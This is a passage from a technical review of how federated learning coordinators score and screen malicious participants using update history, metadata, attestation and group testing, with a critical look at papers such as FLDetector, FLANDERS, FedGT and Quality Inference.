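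A recent experiment suggests that scores based on past rounds can separate malicious participants from honest ones well. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, trained a digit classifier with 50 participants, a fifth of whom flipped labels. With moderately skewed data, screening each round separately rejected 95.8% of malicious updates but also 9.7% of honest ones. By the end of training, the participants' trust scores separated the two groups completely. With strongly skewed data, the screening rejected 23.1% of honest updates, and the final trust scores of the two groups overlapped slightly.

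The basic trust score depends only partly on a participant's history, with 70% coming from the latest round and 20% from a moving average. Much of the other evidence takes a lot of computation to gather, because the coordinator evaluates every submitted update on 1,000 validation images. This amounts to a direct test of each participant in each round.

### Predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each update with a prediction from the same participant's previous one. An honest participant computes a gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss rises on its own data. When the shared model changes slightly between rounds, this gradient should change in a predictable way:

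$$\hat g_k^t = g_k^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_k^{t-1}$ is the participant's last update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. The coordinator estimates $\hat H^t$ from changes in the shared model and the combined updates over the last ten rounds, and uses the same estimate for every participant.

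In a model with one parameter, suppose a participant's last gradient was 2.0, the estimated Hessian is 0.5 and the model has moved by −0.4. The predicted gradient is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. An honest participant might send 1.82, an error of 0.02. If it reversed the sign this round and sent −1.82, the error would be 3.62. If it had also reversed its previous update, the prediction would be −2.2 and the error would be 0.38, which is much smaller than 3.62 but still 19 times the honest error.

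The coordinator then turns the errors into scores in three steps:

1. It measures the distance between each participant's predicted and actual update.
2. It divides each distance by the sum of all participants' distances, so that rounds are comparable.
3. It averages each participant's results over the last ten rounds.

If a statistical test finds more than one group among the scores, the coordinator splits the participants into two clusters. It then removes the higher-scoring cluster, without testing anyone, and restarts training.

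In the main experiments, 28% of participants were malicious and everyone took part in every round. On handwritten characters from 300 writers, FLDetector flagged every malicious participant under each of four attacks. Its false positive rate was at most 3% when the coordinator combined updates with a robust method such as the median, and up to 20% with plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because robust methods give a better estimate of the Hessian. The hardest case was a stealthy backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where FLDetector wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of honest participants and missed 0% to 36% of malicious ones. At a false positive rate of 15%, it would flag 147 honest participants in the invented population, almost three times as many as the coordinator can test.

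The prediction formula contributes a good deal to these results. Under an untargeted attack on the handwriting task, with the median as the combining method, FLDetector classified every participant correctly. A version without the Hessian, which predicted that each participant would repeat its previous update, classified 67% correctly, and a version that scored only the norm classified 13% correctly. Against some backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the version without the Hessian did about as well as the full one.

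FLDetector becomes less accurate once participants' data differ beyond a certain point. A participant with unusual data may have a Hessian very different from the shared estimate, so its honest updates can be hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues prove that malicious participants have higher expected scores, but only for identically distributed data and small learning rates. Their proof also assumes that the attacker's previous update was honest, so it applies more directly to a participant that has just started to attack than to one that has attacked from the beginning.

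Other methods use a simpler prediction. *FLARE* and *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) compare an update with a moving average of the participant's own past updates. In STAR-FL's formula, the average already includes the update being checked, which makes every participant look more consistent. For example, if the new update is at right angles to the old average, and the two have equal length and weight, the update's cosine similarity is 0.71 with the new average but 0 with the old one. The paper is also unclear about when the coordinator excludes an update. In the text, both the history check and a comparison with other participants must flag it, but in the algorithm, one flag is enough. The algorithm's rule could exclude many more honest participants.

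### Forecasting all participants together

FLANDERS, which Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose, treats the submitted models as a time series. The coordinator arranges them in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per participant and one row per parameter, and forecasts the next matrix from the last:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B$$

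Matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence each other, and $B$ does the same for participants. The coordinator fits both to recent rounds by adjusting one while holding the other fixed, then switching. A participant's risk score is the distance between its actual and forecast columns:

$$s_k^t = \|\theta_k^t - \hat\theta_k^t\|$$

The coordinator keeps a fixed number of the lowest-scoring participants and discards the rest for that round without testing them. Before fitting the next forecast, it fills the discarded participants' columns with their earlier models or with the shared model. Otherwise, a participant that kept sending bad models would soon become predictable and get a low score.

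To save computation, the experiments used only 500 randomly chosen parameters and two past rounds. $A$ still has 250,000 entries, but two rounds with 100 participants provide only 100,000 numbers to fit them to, so many different choices of $A$ would fit those rounds equally well. This did not seem to matter in the tests with 80% malicious participants, where detection stayed perfect with anywhere from 100 to 500 parameters.

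Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS against four attacks on four image data sets with moderately skewed data. When 20% of participants were malicious, its precision and its recall (the share of malicious participants it caught) were both 100% in 13 of the 16 combinations. In the other three, which all involved an attack that searches for the most damaging update, both were 58% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on two simpler data sets. Picking participants at random would have achieved 20%. When 80% of participants were malicious, precision and recall were 100% in every combination.

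These results are impressive, but precision equals recall in every test, which means that FLANDERS flagged exactly as many participants as were malicious. A real coordinator would not know how many were malicious. One of the attacks, adding large random noise, was also very easy to detect. In a separate run on handwritten digits, participants using it scored 211 on average, compared with 1.2 for honest ones. For the attack that searches for the most damaging update, the averages were 0.64 for malicious participants and 0.54 for honest ones.

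In the tests with 20% malicious participants, FLDetector's precision was 18% to 22%, no better than chance. But the experiment chose a new set of malicious participants every round, and Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-round average is of little use when participants' behavior changes each round. The result therefore doesn't show that FLDetector fails against persistent attackers. When attackers knew exactly which parameters FLANDERS forecast, adding it to plain averaging lowered accuracy on the digit task from 78% to 65%, because it gave some attackers lower scores than honest participants.

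### Looking for a change before scoring individuals

In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues use history to decide whether to inspect a round more closely. They first posted their method, now called CustodianFL, in 2023 and presented it at a workshop in February 2026. In the first stage, the coordinator uses cosine similarity to compare each participant's new model with that participant's previous model and with the last shared model. If any similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the second stage begins. Otherwise, the coordinator accepts all participants.

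The second stage scores every participant, including those that did not set off the alarm. The score is the distance between a participant's model and the last shared model, and the coordinator removes everyone whose score exceeds

$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that round. History therefore determines when the coordinator looks, but a single-round statistic determines whom it removes, again without a direct test. A coordinator could instead use the alarm to decide when to spend its test budget.

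With ten participants, four of them malicious, the first stage was correct at least 93% of the time at $\gamma = 0.5$. The attacks in this test replaced the weights with random ones or tried to substitute a poisoned model for the shared one. The first stage would probably miss smaller changes, because the cosine compares whole models, or one layer of them, and all participants start from the same model. If the shared model has a length of 100, an update of length 5 at right angles to it gives a cosine of 0.999. The update would need a length of 173 to lower the cosine to 0.5.

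The second stage worked best at $\lambda = 0.5$, where it caught all 400 malicious submissions in 100 rounds of the random-weight attack and removed no honest ones. The cut-off probably had to be this low because the attackers inflated the mean and standard deviation. If four of ten participants have equally high scores, those scores can be at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a cut-off of 1.5 would miss all four. But if the first stage raised a false alarm in a round without attackers, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove about 31% of honest participants, assuming their scores followed a normal distribution.

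### Newcomers and rarely selected participants

None of these methods can compare a newcomer with its own past. For newcomers, FLANDERS and CustodianFL instead use the distance from or similarity to the shared model, so the score depends on a single round. A moving average needs a starting value. Shrestha and Joshi start every participant at a trust of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a guess because the coordinator has no information about them yet.

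Starting newcomers with a high risk score does them little harm if it leads only to a test, but the tests could use up the budget when many join at once. If the score sets their weight or excludes them, newcomers are penalized for lacking a record they have had no chance to build. Starting them with a low risk score gives participants with bad records a reason to return under new identities. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, since history is useful only if identities stay fixed. If phones join anonymously, the coordinator may not be able to keep individual histories.

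Participants that are rarely selected also have little history to score. If a coordinator randomly picks 300 of 30,000 phones each round, a phone takes part once in 100 rounds on average, and collecting ten rounds of evidence about it takes about 1,000 rounds. FLANDERS forecasts only from the previous round, so it would treat about 99% of the selected phones as newcomers. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tens or hundreds of participants better than millions.

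Some systems also lower a participant's trust while it is absent. Shrestha and Joshi multiply trust by $e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.98, for each idle round. This makes little difference when participants return every five rounds, as in their experiment, but an honest participant would lose 86% of its trust if the coordinator did not pick it for 99 rounds.

### Changes in data and conduct

Honest participants change too. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating a different group of patients, and its updates will then no longer match its earlier ones. A forecast-based score will rise at first and fall again once the new data are part of the history. A score that measures distance from the other participants may stay high as long as the new data remain unusual.

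A good record can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose a participant scores 1 for 50 rounds and 2.5 for the next five. Its plain average is only 1.14, but its moving average with $\rho = 0.2$ is 2.01, the same as for a participant that scored 2.5 from the start. A moving average therefore limits how much past good conduct can protect a participant.

A score computed from a participant's history may retain evidence of bad conduct for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues had malicious participants attack in 50 of every 100 rounds. Their scores rose quickly when the attack began but returned to about the honest level when it stopped. FLDetector could identify them around ten rounds into the first attack. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a way to extend the response. The coordinator sets a counter after an anomaly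 and reduces it by one in each normal round. Until the counter reaches zero, the coordinator gives the participant less weight without testing it first.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out in their criticism of SafeguardSGD that permanent exclusion is riskier. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that readmits everyone at regular intervals, so that a participant with a temporary fault can contribute again. *AntiFLipper* (2025) instead excludes a participant after a fixed number of rounds with low trust. Its proof shows that such participants will be excluded, but doesn't establish that they are malicious.

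## Scores computed from metadata

A participant's record can also include metadata that accompanies its updates, such as a sample count, a loss and an arrival time. These take up only a few bytes, so they add almost no overhead to scoring. Their value as evidence depends on who controls them.

Reported metadata are claims the participant makes about itself. Observed metadata are the coordinator's measurements. Attested metadata come from protected hardware inside the participant's device, which signs its measurements with a key the device's ordinary software cannot read.

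| Metadata | Source | What a deviation could mean | Innocent explanation | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample count | Reported | A bid for more weight | A heavy user or a large hospital | Send another number |
| Training loss | Reported | Poisoned data, or no training | New or difficult data | Send another number |
| Device type | Reported | A server posing as a phone | A rare model | Send another name |
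| Arrival time | Observed | Skipped training | Fast or slow hardware, a poor connection | Wait before sending |
| Participation | Observed | Attacks in chosen rounds only | A flat battery, another time zone | Keep a normal schedule |
| File format | Observed | Home-made software | An outdated version | Copy the official format |
| Account age | Observed | A new fake account | A new user | Open accounts early |
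| Attestation | Attested | Modified software | A phone without the right hardware | Break the hardware's protection |

### Inflated sample counts

Because FedAvg weights updates by sample count, a false count can even reverse the direction in which a parameter moves. Suppose ten participants hold 100 examples each. Nine send an update of +0.1 to some parameter, and the tenth sends −0.5. With honest counts, the parameter moves by

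$$\frac{900(0.1) + 100(-0.5)}{1000} = 0.04$$

If the tenth participant claims 300 examples, its weight rises from 10% to 25% and the parameter moves the other way:

$$\frac{900(0.1) + 300(-0.5)}{1200} = -0.05$$

The update itself is the same in both cases, so scores based on its length or direction do not change.

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. The coordinator picked 10 of 100 participants each round, and one participant claimed three times its real amount of data. On CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed data, this false count lowered accuracy by 2.58 percentage points under FedAvg and by up to 3.79 points under three other algorithms.

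Wu and colleagues also propose FedDua, a check that estimates how much data a participant trained on from how far its model moved. If the model moved a distance of 6 and the average training step covered 0.1, the participant took roughly 60 steps. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of examples. A correction factor allows for steps that partly cancel out.

FedDua is vulnerable because participants compute the average gradient and the correction factor themselves. A participant could report a gradient a third of its true size, which would triple the estimate and make a false count look right. The coordinator compares the correction factor with values from its own trial runs, but the paper describes no such check on the gradient. A participant could also train on every example three times. FedDua warns participants whose counts look false and excludes those that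 persist, without a direct test.

A high example count is weak evidence of lying, because honest counts vary widely. *UA-FedRec* (2022) describes a news-recommendation data set in which honest participants held 23.35 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 45.24, and the largest held 691. The honest participant with 691 examples has a z-score of 14.8, while a dishonest one that claimed 200, more than eight times the average, would score only 3.9.

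A false count can do harm without being unusually high. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* tests attackers that hold 100 images each but claim about 2,500, the number each of the other participants holds. When 8 of 20 participants did this, accuracy fell by about 20% under two distance-based defences, compared with 2% to 5% when attackers flipped labels or signs. Ignoring the counts and weighting everyone equally would not help, because the false counts already give the attackers about the same weight as everyone else.

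Some participants may exaggerate without wanting to damage the model. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that a participant can benefit from magnifying its update because the shared model then fits its data better, though this may harm other participants. Inflating a sample count similarly gives a participant extra influence.

Comparing reported numbers with estimates helps only if the estimates are independent. Vatani and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *FedSelect-ME*, exclude participants whose reported energy use differs too much from the coordinator's estimate, without testing them. The estimate is

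$$E_k = a\,n_k + b\,P$$

where $P$ is the number of model parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. But $n_k$ is the participant's own sample count, so a participant that inflates its count and its energy use to match will pass. The comparison also converts both values with the formula $x/(1+x)$, which hides exaggeration at the top of the scale. Reporting double the true value produces a difference of 0.17 if the true value is 0.5, but only 0.01 if it is 50. The paper includes no experiment with dishonest participants.

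### The trend of the reported loss

A participant's training loss normally falls as the shared model improves. FL-LTD, the method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, looks for participants whose loss does not follow this pattern. It computes the relative change since the previous round:

$$\delta_k^t = \frac{|\ell_k^t - \ell_k^{t-1}|}{\ell_k^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

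Here $\ell_k^t$ is the loss that participant $k$ reports in round $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The coordinator flags a participant if $\delta$ exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a participant if $\delta$ is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the participant is not really training.

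If the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.72, $\delta$ is 0.10. If it then jumps to 2.16, $\delta$ is 2.0. If it returns to 0.72 in the next round, $\delta$ is 0.67, so a single bad report can cause two flags.

A flag starts the counter described earlier, which keeps the participant's weight low for several rounds. With a counter of 5, an honest participant that is falsely flagged once every five rounds never regains its full weight. All unflagged participants get the same weight regardless of their sample counts, so inflating a count doesn't increase a participant's weight.

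The paper mentions a warm-up phase in which all participants' losses were stable before the attack began, but its algorithm has no rule for early rounds. Such a rule seems necessary, since honest participants' losses usually change fastest at the start. The rule would also have to cover returning participants. If the loss on a phone's data fell from 1.0 to 0.2 while the phone was away, its $\delta$ would be 0.8 on its return.

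The experiment had five participants, one of them dishonest, with handwritten digits split unevenly among them. After 20 rounds, the model was 84% accurate with FL-LTD and 41% with FedAvg. The paper gives neither the thresholds nor the false positive rate, and four honest participants would be too few to estimate that rate well.

A bigger problem is that the attacker manipulated the reported loss, which is the number the coordinator was monitoring. The experiment shows that the coordinator can notice erratic false reports, but it does not test an attacker that sends a harmful update with an invented loss that falls by, say, 5% every round. FL-LTD would probably not flag that attacker. The paper also does not explain why FedAvg did so badly. FedAvg does not use the reported loss, so a false report alone cannot change the model, and something else must have lowered the accuracy.

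*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests harmful updates together with false losses. On a handwritten-digit task with 200 participants, 40% reversed their gradients, added a little noise, and reported losses between the honest average and one standard deviation below it. The defence still cut their average weight from about 0.005 to below 0.0001 without a direct test. But the defence could use the gradients as well as the losses, and reversed gradients are fairly easy to recognise by their direction, so the result is not evidence that loss reports alone would have exposed these attackers.

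### Timing and participation

An update that arrives too soon may come from a participant that skipped the training, and updates that always arrive together may come from many accounts on one machine. However, a participant that skipped the training can delay its update, so timing is likely to catch only careless participants.

Arrival times also vary widely among honest participants. Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices*, trained a speech model on five small computers that differed in power but held similar data. The two weakest took 6 to 9 times as long to train as the strongest and about 7 times as long to exchange updates. Each also dropped out two or three times in 60 rounds. When the coordinator stopped waiting for every device, the two strongest supplied up to 80.2% of all updates and the weakest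 as little as 4.5%. A score based on slowness or absence would have ranked the weakest devices as the riskiest, although every device followed the rules.

Identical hardware doesn't remove the variation. Hayek, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Assumptions*, ran 150 experiments on Raspberry Pi computers connected by 5G. The same device was consistently last in only about 70% of the experiments. In the rest, devices that finished training at about the same time slowed each other's uploads, so a participant's arrival time depended partly on what the others were doing. Unrelated network traffic raised the average communication time from 3.67 to 6.56 seconds.

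Training also took longer on devices with more examples, so training time may provide a rough check on reported sample counts. A participant that claims 6,000 examples but finishes as quickly as a similar device with 600 deserves a closer look. This comparison requires the coordinator to know how fast each device is, and participants usually report their device type too.

A phone's time zone also affects when it can participate. Google's system trains only when a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, which happens mostly at night. Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones in a mainly American population vary fourfold over 24 hours. A phone in Asia would tend to be available when most of the others are not, and people in some countries rarely have an unmetered connection.

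On average, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out of a round. At that rate, 59 to 98 of the 980 honest participants in the invented population would drop out of a typical round, which is more than the coordinator can test. Honest participants can also send files in the wrong format, since their phones may run software many months out of date.

Recent studies of availability also suggest that absence is normal. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses records from real phones in which only about 10% to 22% were available, in bursts. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) examines records in which most devices were available less than 40% of the time. It also points out that availability can depend on the kind of data a device holds, in which case a score that penalises absence would penalise participants with that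 kind of data.

Mohammadi and Hayek's experiments had no dishonest participants, so they show how much timing varies among honest participants but not whether dishonest participants' timing differs. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how well arrival time alone separates honest from dishonest participants. Schemes such as FLARE and Gauntlet use timing alongside other signals.

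### Hardware attestation

Google's check that phones are genuine is a simple form of attestation. *Project Florida* (2023), a federated learning platform, requires a certificate that describes a device's hardware, software and configuration before the device can join.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation to the training itself. In its system, Sentinel, protected hardware records which parts of the program ran and whether anything tampered with the settings, loaded data, gradients or loss. The hardware signs this record together with a fresh random number from the coordinator, so a participant cannot reuse an old report.

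Sentinel is a pass-or-fail check, and it excludes any update that fails. It made training 8.7% to 20% slower on a Raspberry Pi, but the coordinator needed at most 6.33 milliseconds to check a report. The coordinator could check 1,000 reports one after another in about six seconds, so it would not need to rank participants first.

In simulations with 100 participants, targeted attacks never succeeded against Sentinel but succeeded up to 49.5% of the time against FLTrust. The attacks either redirected the training program or replaced its update, both of which Sentinel monitors for. Sentinel cannot verify that the data are true, so a genuine device with its camera pointed at misleading pictures could pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a full defence against physical attacks needs more research.

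A coordinator can also use attestation as one part of a score. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) combines the time since a car accessory's last attestation and its number of repeated signature attempts with evidence from its updates. The coordinator accepts updates that score above 0.62, rejects those below 0.45 and gives the rest less weight. It may require some devices in the middle group to attest again, but it rejects or down-weights updates without waiting for a test.

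When 20% of participants were malicious, this system accepted 18.7% of compromised updates and 88.9% of honest ones. All the data were synthetic, and no experiment isolated the effect of attestation. An old attestation may simply mean that a device has been offline. Neither Puppala nor Zhang and colleagues measured attestation as a risk signal among real participants.

### Personal information in metadata

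A server that monitors devices also collects information about their owners. If a phone trains only while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, its arrival times can reveal roughly when its owner sleeps, and a sudden shift of several hours suggests a trip to another time zone. The sample count may show how heavily someone uses an app, and the phone model may hint at their income. An attestation certificate could contain enough detail to recognise a device even after its owner opens a new account.

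Analysing logs only in aggregate, as Google did, reduces this problem, but a coordinator that scores participants on their history has to link records to each participant. It can still collect less data, for example by storing only whether an update arrived on time instead of the exact time.

*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes how a device can prove that it has a valid certificate without revealing its identity. The device registers once and receives a handle, a kind of pseudonym, for its later contributions. Anyone who can see the handle can still link those contributions and learn the owner's daily routine from their timing.

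## Scoring when individual updates are hidden

Most of the scores described so far require the coordinator to see each participant's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. Local differential privacy lets the coordinator see each update, but only after the participant has added random noise to it.

### What secure aggregation hides

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) describes a protocol in which every pair of participants agrees on secret random numbers, one for each parameter. One member of the pair adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them, so they cancel when the updates are summed.

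Suppose A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. A and B share the secret number 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 70. They send:

- A: 3 + 40 + 25 = 68
- B: 5 − 40 + 70 = 35
- C: 4 − 25 − 70 = −91, which wraps around to 9

The three numbers add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum of 3, 5 and 4. On their own, 68, 35 and 9 look random to the coordinator, so their lengths, directions and distances reveal nothing about the participants. The coordinator can check whether the sum harms the model, but can't tell who caused the harm.

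The protocol can also hide sample counts. FedAvg needs only the total count and the sum of the weighted updates, so participants can weight their own updates before masking them. The coordinator then cannot detect an inflated count.

The coordinator can still see some metadata. It passes messages between the participants, so it knows who took part, who dropped out and whose message came late. It needs to know who dropped out because the remaining participants have to help remove the secret numbers they shared with anyone who left. The coordinator can also see account age and hardware attestation if the system collects them, and reported losses unless the participants mask those too.

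With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol. In a later version, participants share secrets with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the server's communication and checking then grow as $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$ for $N$ participants.

### How noise blurs an update

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect what a participant sends. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, with smaller values giving more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analyse the common method of adding normally distributed noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

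$$s = \frac{2G\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $G$ is the maximum length of a gradient and $b$ is the batch size. With $G=1$, $b=100$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, $s$ is 0.21.

The noise across all $d$ parameters has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$. Adding it to an update of length 1 increases the length to about $\sqrt{1+ds^2}$, and the cosine between the noisy and clean updates is about $1/\sqrt{1+ds^2}$. If two participants compute the same update and add independent noise, the cosine between the results is about $1/(1+ds^2)$.

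| Parameters | Length with noise | Cosine with clean version | Cosine between two noisy copies | Typical cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.047 | 0.0022 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 212 | 0.0047 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

With a million parameters, two updates that were identical before noise was added are far too weakly similar afterward to distinguish from chance, so ranking participants by comparing them in pairs is practically random. Comparing each update with a clean reference, like the one in FLTrust, works better, because a noisy update's cosine with its own clean version is still more than four times the chance level. That figure assumes that honest updates match the reference perfectly before noise is added. If their cosine with the reference were 0.2 at that point, the noise would reduce it to about the chance level.

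Length also becomes much less informative. In the largest model, a participant that multiplies its update by ten before adding noise increases the length of the result only from 211.95 to 212.19, while random variation between participants is about 0.15. A dishonest participant can also skip the noise and send a harmful update of length 212, at right angles to the usual direction. Its length and direction would both look ordinary, but it would move the model as far as 212 honest participants all pushing the same way.

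Guerraoui and colleagues show that this noise undermines the usual guarantees of robust combining rules such as Krum and the median. The condition behind those guarantees can hold only if batches grow with the square root of the number of parameters or, for some rules, if very few participants are dishonest. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, they calculate that batches would need more than 5,000 examples. In an experiment with only 69 parameters and 5 dishonest participants out of 11, training withstood either noise or an attack alone with batches of 50, but withstanding both took batches of 500.

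A better combining rule cannot remove the problem entirely. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) cites a proof that the error of any method with both protections includes a term proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2 n)$, where $n$ is the number of participants. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), participants add some noise that cancels between pairs and some independent noise. This should make the sum more accurate, but the individual updates that a coordinator would score remain noisy. FLARE nevertheless computes its reputation scores from noisy updates.

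Noise may be especially harmful to what a model learns from rare data. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise network attacks, using the median to combine noisy updates. It detected 80% to 100% of computer worms at $\varepsilon=3$ but only 20% at $\varepsilon=1$, whether or not any participants were dishonest. They suggest that noise makes honest updates about rare attacks overlap with dishonest ones, though they call this a working hypothesis. The evidence is thin because there were only five worm examples, and every run with noise also used the median, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

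### FedGT: testing overlapping groups

A coordinator can recover part of what secure aggregation hides by running it on small, overlapping groups of participants. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from several people and tests each pool. The coordinator sees the sum of each group's models, tests it, and works out which participants best explain the results.

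An assignment matrix records who is in which group. One of their examples has five participants and two groups:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a group and each column is a participant, so group 1 contains participants 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains 2, 3 and 5. A group is contaminated if at least one member is dishonest. If tests were perfect, a clean result would mean that every member of the group is honest.

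Real tests make mistakes, so the coordinator has to work with probabilities. Suppose each participant has a 20% chance of being dishonest, each test is wrong 5% of the time, and both groups test positive. If participant 2 is dishonest, both groups are contaminated and the chance of this result is $0.95^2 = 0.90$. If participant 2 is honest, each group still has a 36% chance of containing another dishonest member. It then tests positive with probability $0.36 \times 0.95 + 0.64 \times 0.05 = 0.374$, and both groups do so with probability 0.14. The chance that participant 2 is dishonest is therefore

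$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.90}{0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.14} \approx 0.62$$

The same calculation for everyone gives a ranking:

| Participant | Groups | Chance of dishonesty if both groups test positive | Chance of dishonesty if only group 1 tests positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 49% |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 62% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 32% | 49% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% | 2% |

Participants 1 and 4 always tie because they belong to the same group and no other. Testing each one directly could show whether it is dishonest, but FedGT flags participants and removes them from training without testing them individually. One version estimates the number of dishonest participants and flags that many, and another applies a threshold to the log-odds that a participant is honest.

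For the group tests, the coordinator measures each group model's performance on 100 validation examples and summarises the weights of the model's last layer in a single number. It clusters the groups on these two values and treats the groups in the best-performing cluster as clean and all others as contaminated.

The main experiments put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four and ran the group tests in only one round. In one attack on CIFAR-10, five dishonest participants labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model made this mistake for nearly 40% of horses. The threshold version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3% and the other version to 18.3%.

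FedGT did less well at telling dishonest participants from unusual ones. On a set of skin images that varied greatly between participants, 19.5% of the group tests were wrong under a similar attack, and FedGT removed some honest participants. This sometimes made the model more accurate than removing exactly the dishonest ones because, according to Xhemrishi and colleagues, some honest participants' data were unusual enough to harm the model. FedGT also relies on some groups having no dishonest participants, because it flags everyone if all groups test positive.

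The groups reduce privacy because the coordinator sees smaller sums and can subtract them from each other. If one group contained participants 1 and 2 and another contained 1, 2 and 3, subtraction would reveal participant 3's model. The eight-group design prevents this because every combination of its sums involves at least four participants. It therefore gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four participants rather than all 15. A design with 30 participants in 12 groups of six gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among six.

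A test round takes about twice the usual communication, because the 15 participants fill 32 places across the eight groups. Working out who is dishonest is a bigger obstacle to scaling, because the exact method tracks every possible combination of group results, 256 for eight groups and 4,096 for 12. FedGT is intended for fewer than 50 participants.

A coordinator could divide the hypothetical population of 1,000 into batches of 15, but it would then have to test more than 530 group sums a round. Each test may take less computation than a direct test, but this is still pooled testing rather than a quick score that the coordinator can compute before testing.

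### Quality Inference: learning from who took part

When only some participants join each round, the coordinator can compare rounds instead of forming groups. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, measure how much the shared model's accuracy changes in each round and score the participants who took part. Their method, Quality Inference or QI, uses three rules, named after the film *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*:

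- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants gain a point.
- In the same case, the previous round's participants lose a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, its participants lose a point.

The first two rules rely on the fact that improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so a larger improvement than in the previous round suggests that the data were better this time or worse last time. In an invented example with four participants, A to D:

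| Round | Participants | Change in accuracy (points) | Score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +6 | none |
| 2 | C, D | +1 | none |
| 3 | A, C | +4 | A +1, C +1 − 1, D −1 |
| 4 | B, D | −1 | B −1, D −1 |

D ends with −2, B with −1, C with 0 and A with +1, so D is the most suspect. If D was the only dishonest participant, B lost its point only because it shared a round with D. Such effects should even out over many rounds if the coordinator picks participants at random.

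Pejó and colleagues tested QI for 100 rounds on two image tasks, each with two kinds of network. The results depended heavily on the number of participants. A single attacker that reversed its gradients scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average among five participants, but only 1.4 to 5 points below among 100. Free-riders, which sent an update of zero, were harder to find. A single free-rider among 100 participants scored better than the honest average in two of the four set-ups.

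QI would probably work poorly for large populations of phones, because each phone takes part rarely and always alongside hundreds of others. QI also cannot distinguish between participants who all take part in every round, as a small group of hospitals might. All its experiments used identically distributed data, so they do not show how it would treat honest participants with unusual data.

QI requires only one accuracy measurement per round and no extra communication. The coordinator uses only what it already sees to learn something about individual participants that secure aggregation might seem to hide. Pejó and colleagues regard this as a privacy leak and suggest hiding participants' identities or adding enough noise to mask each participant's whole contribution.

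### Combining groups and rounds

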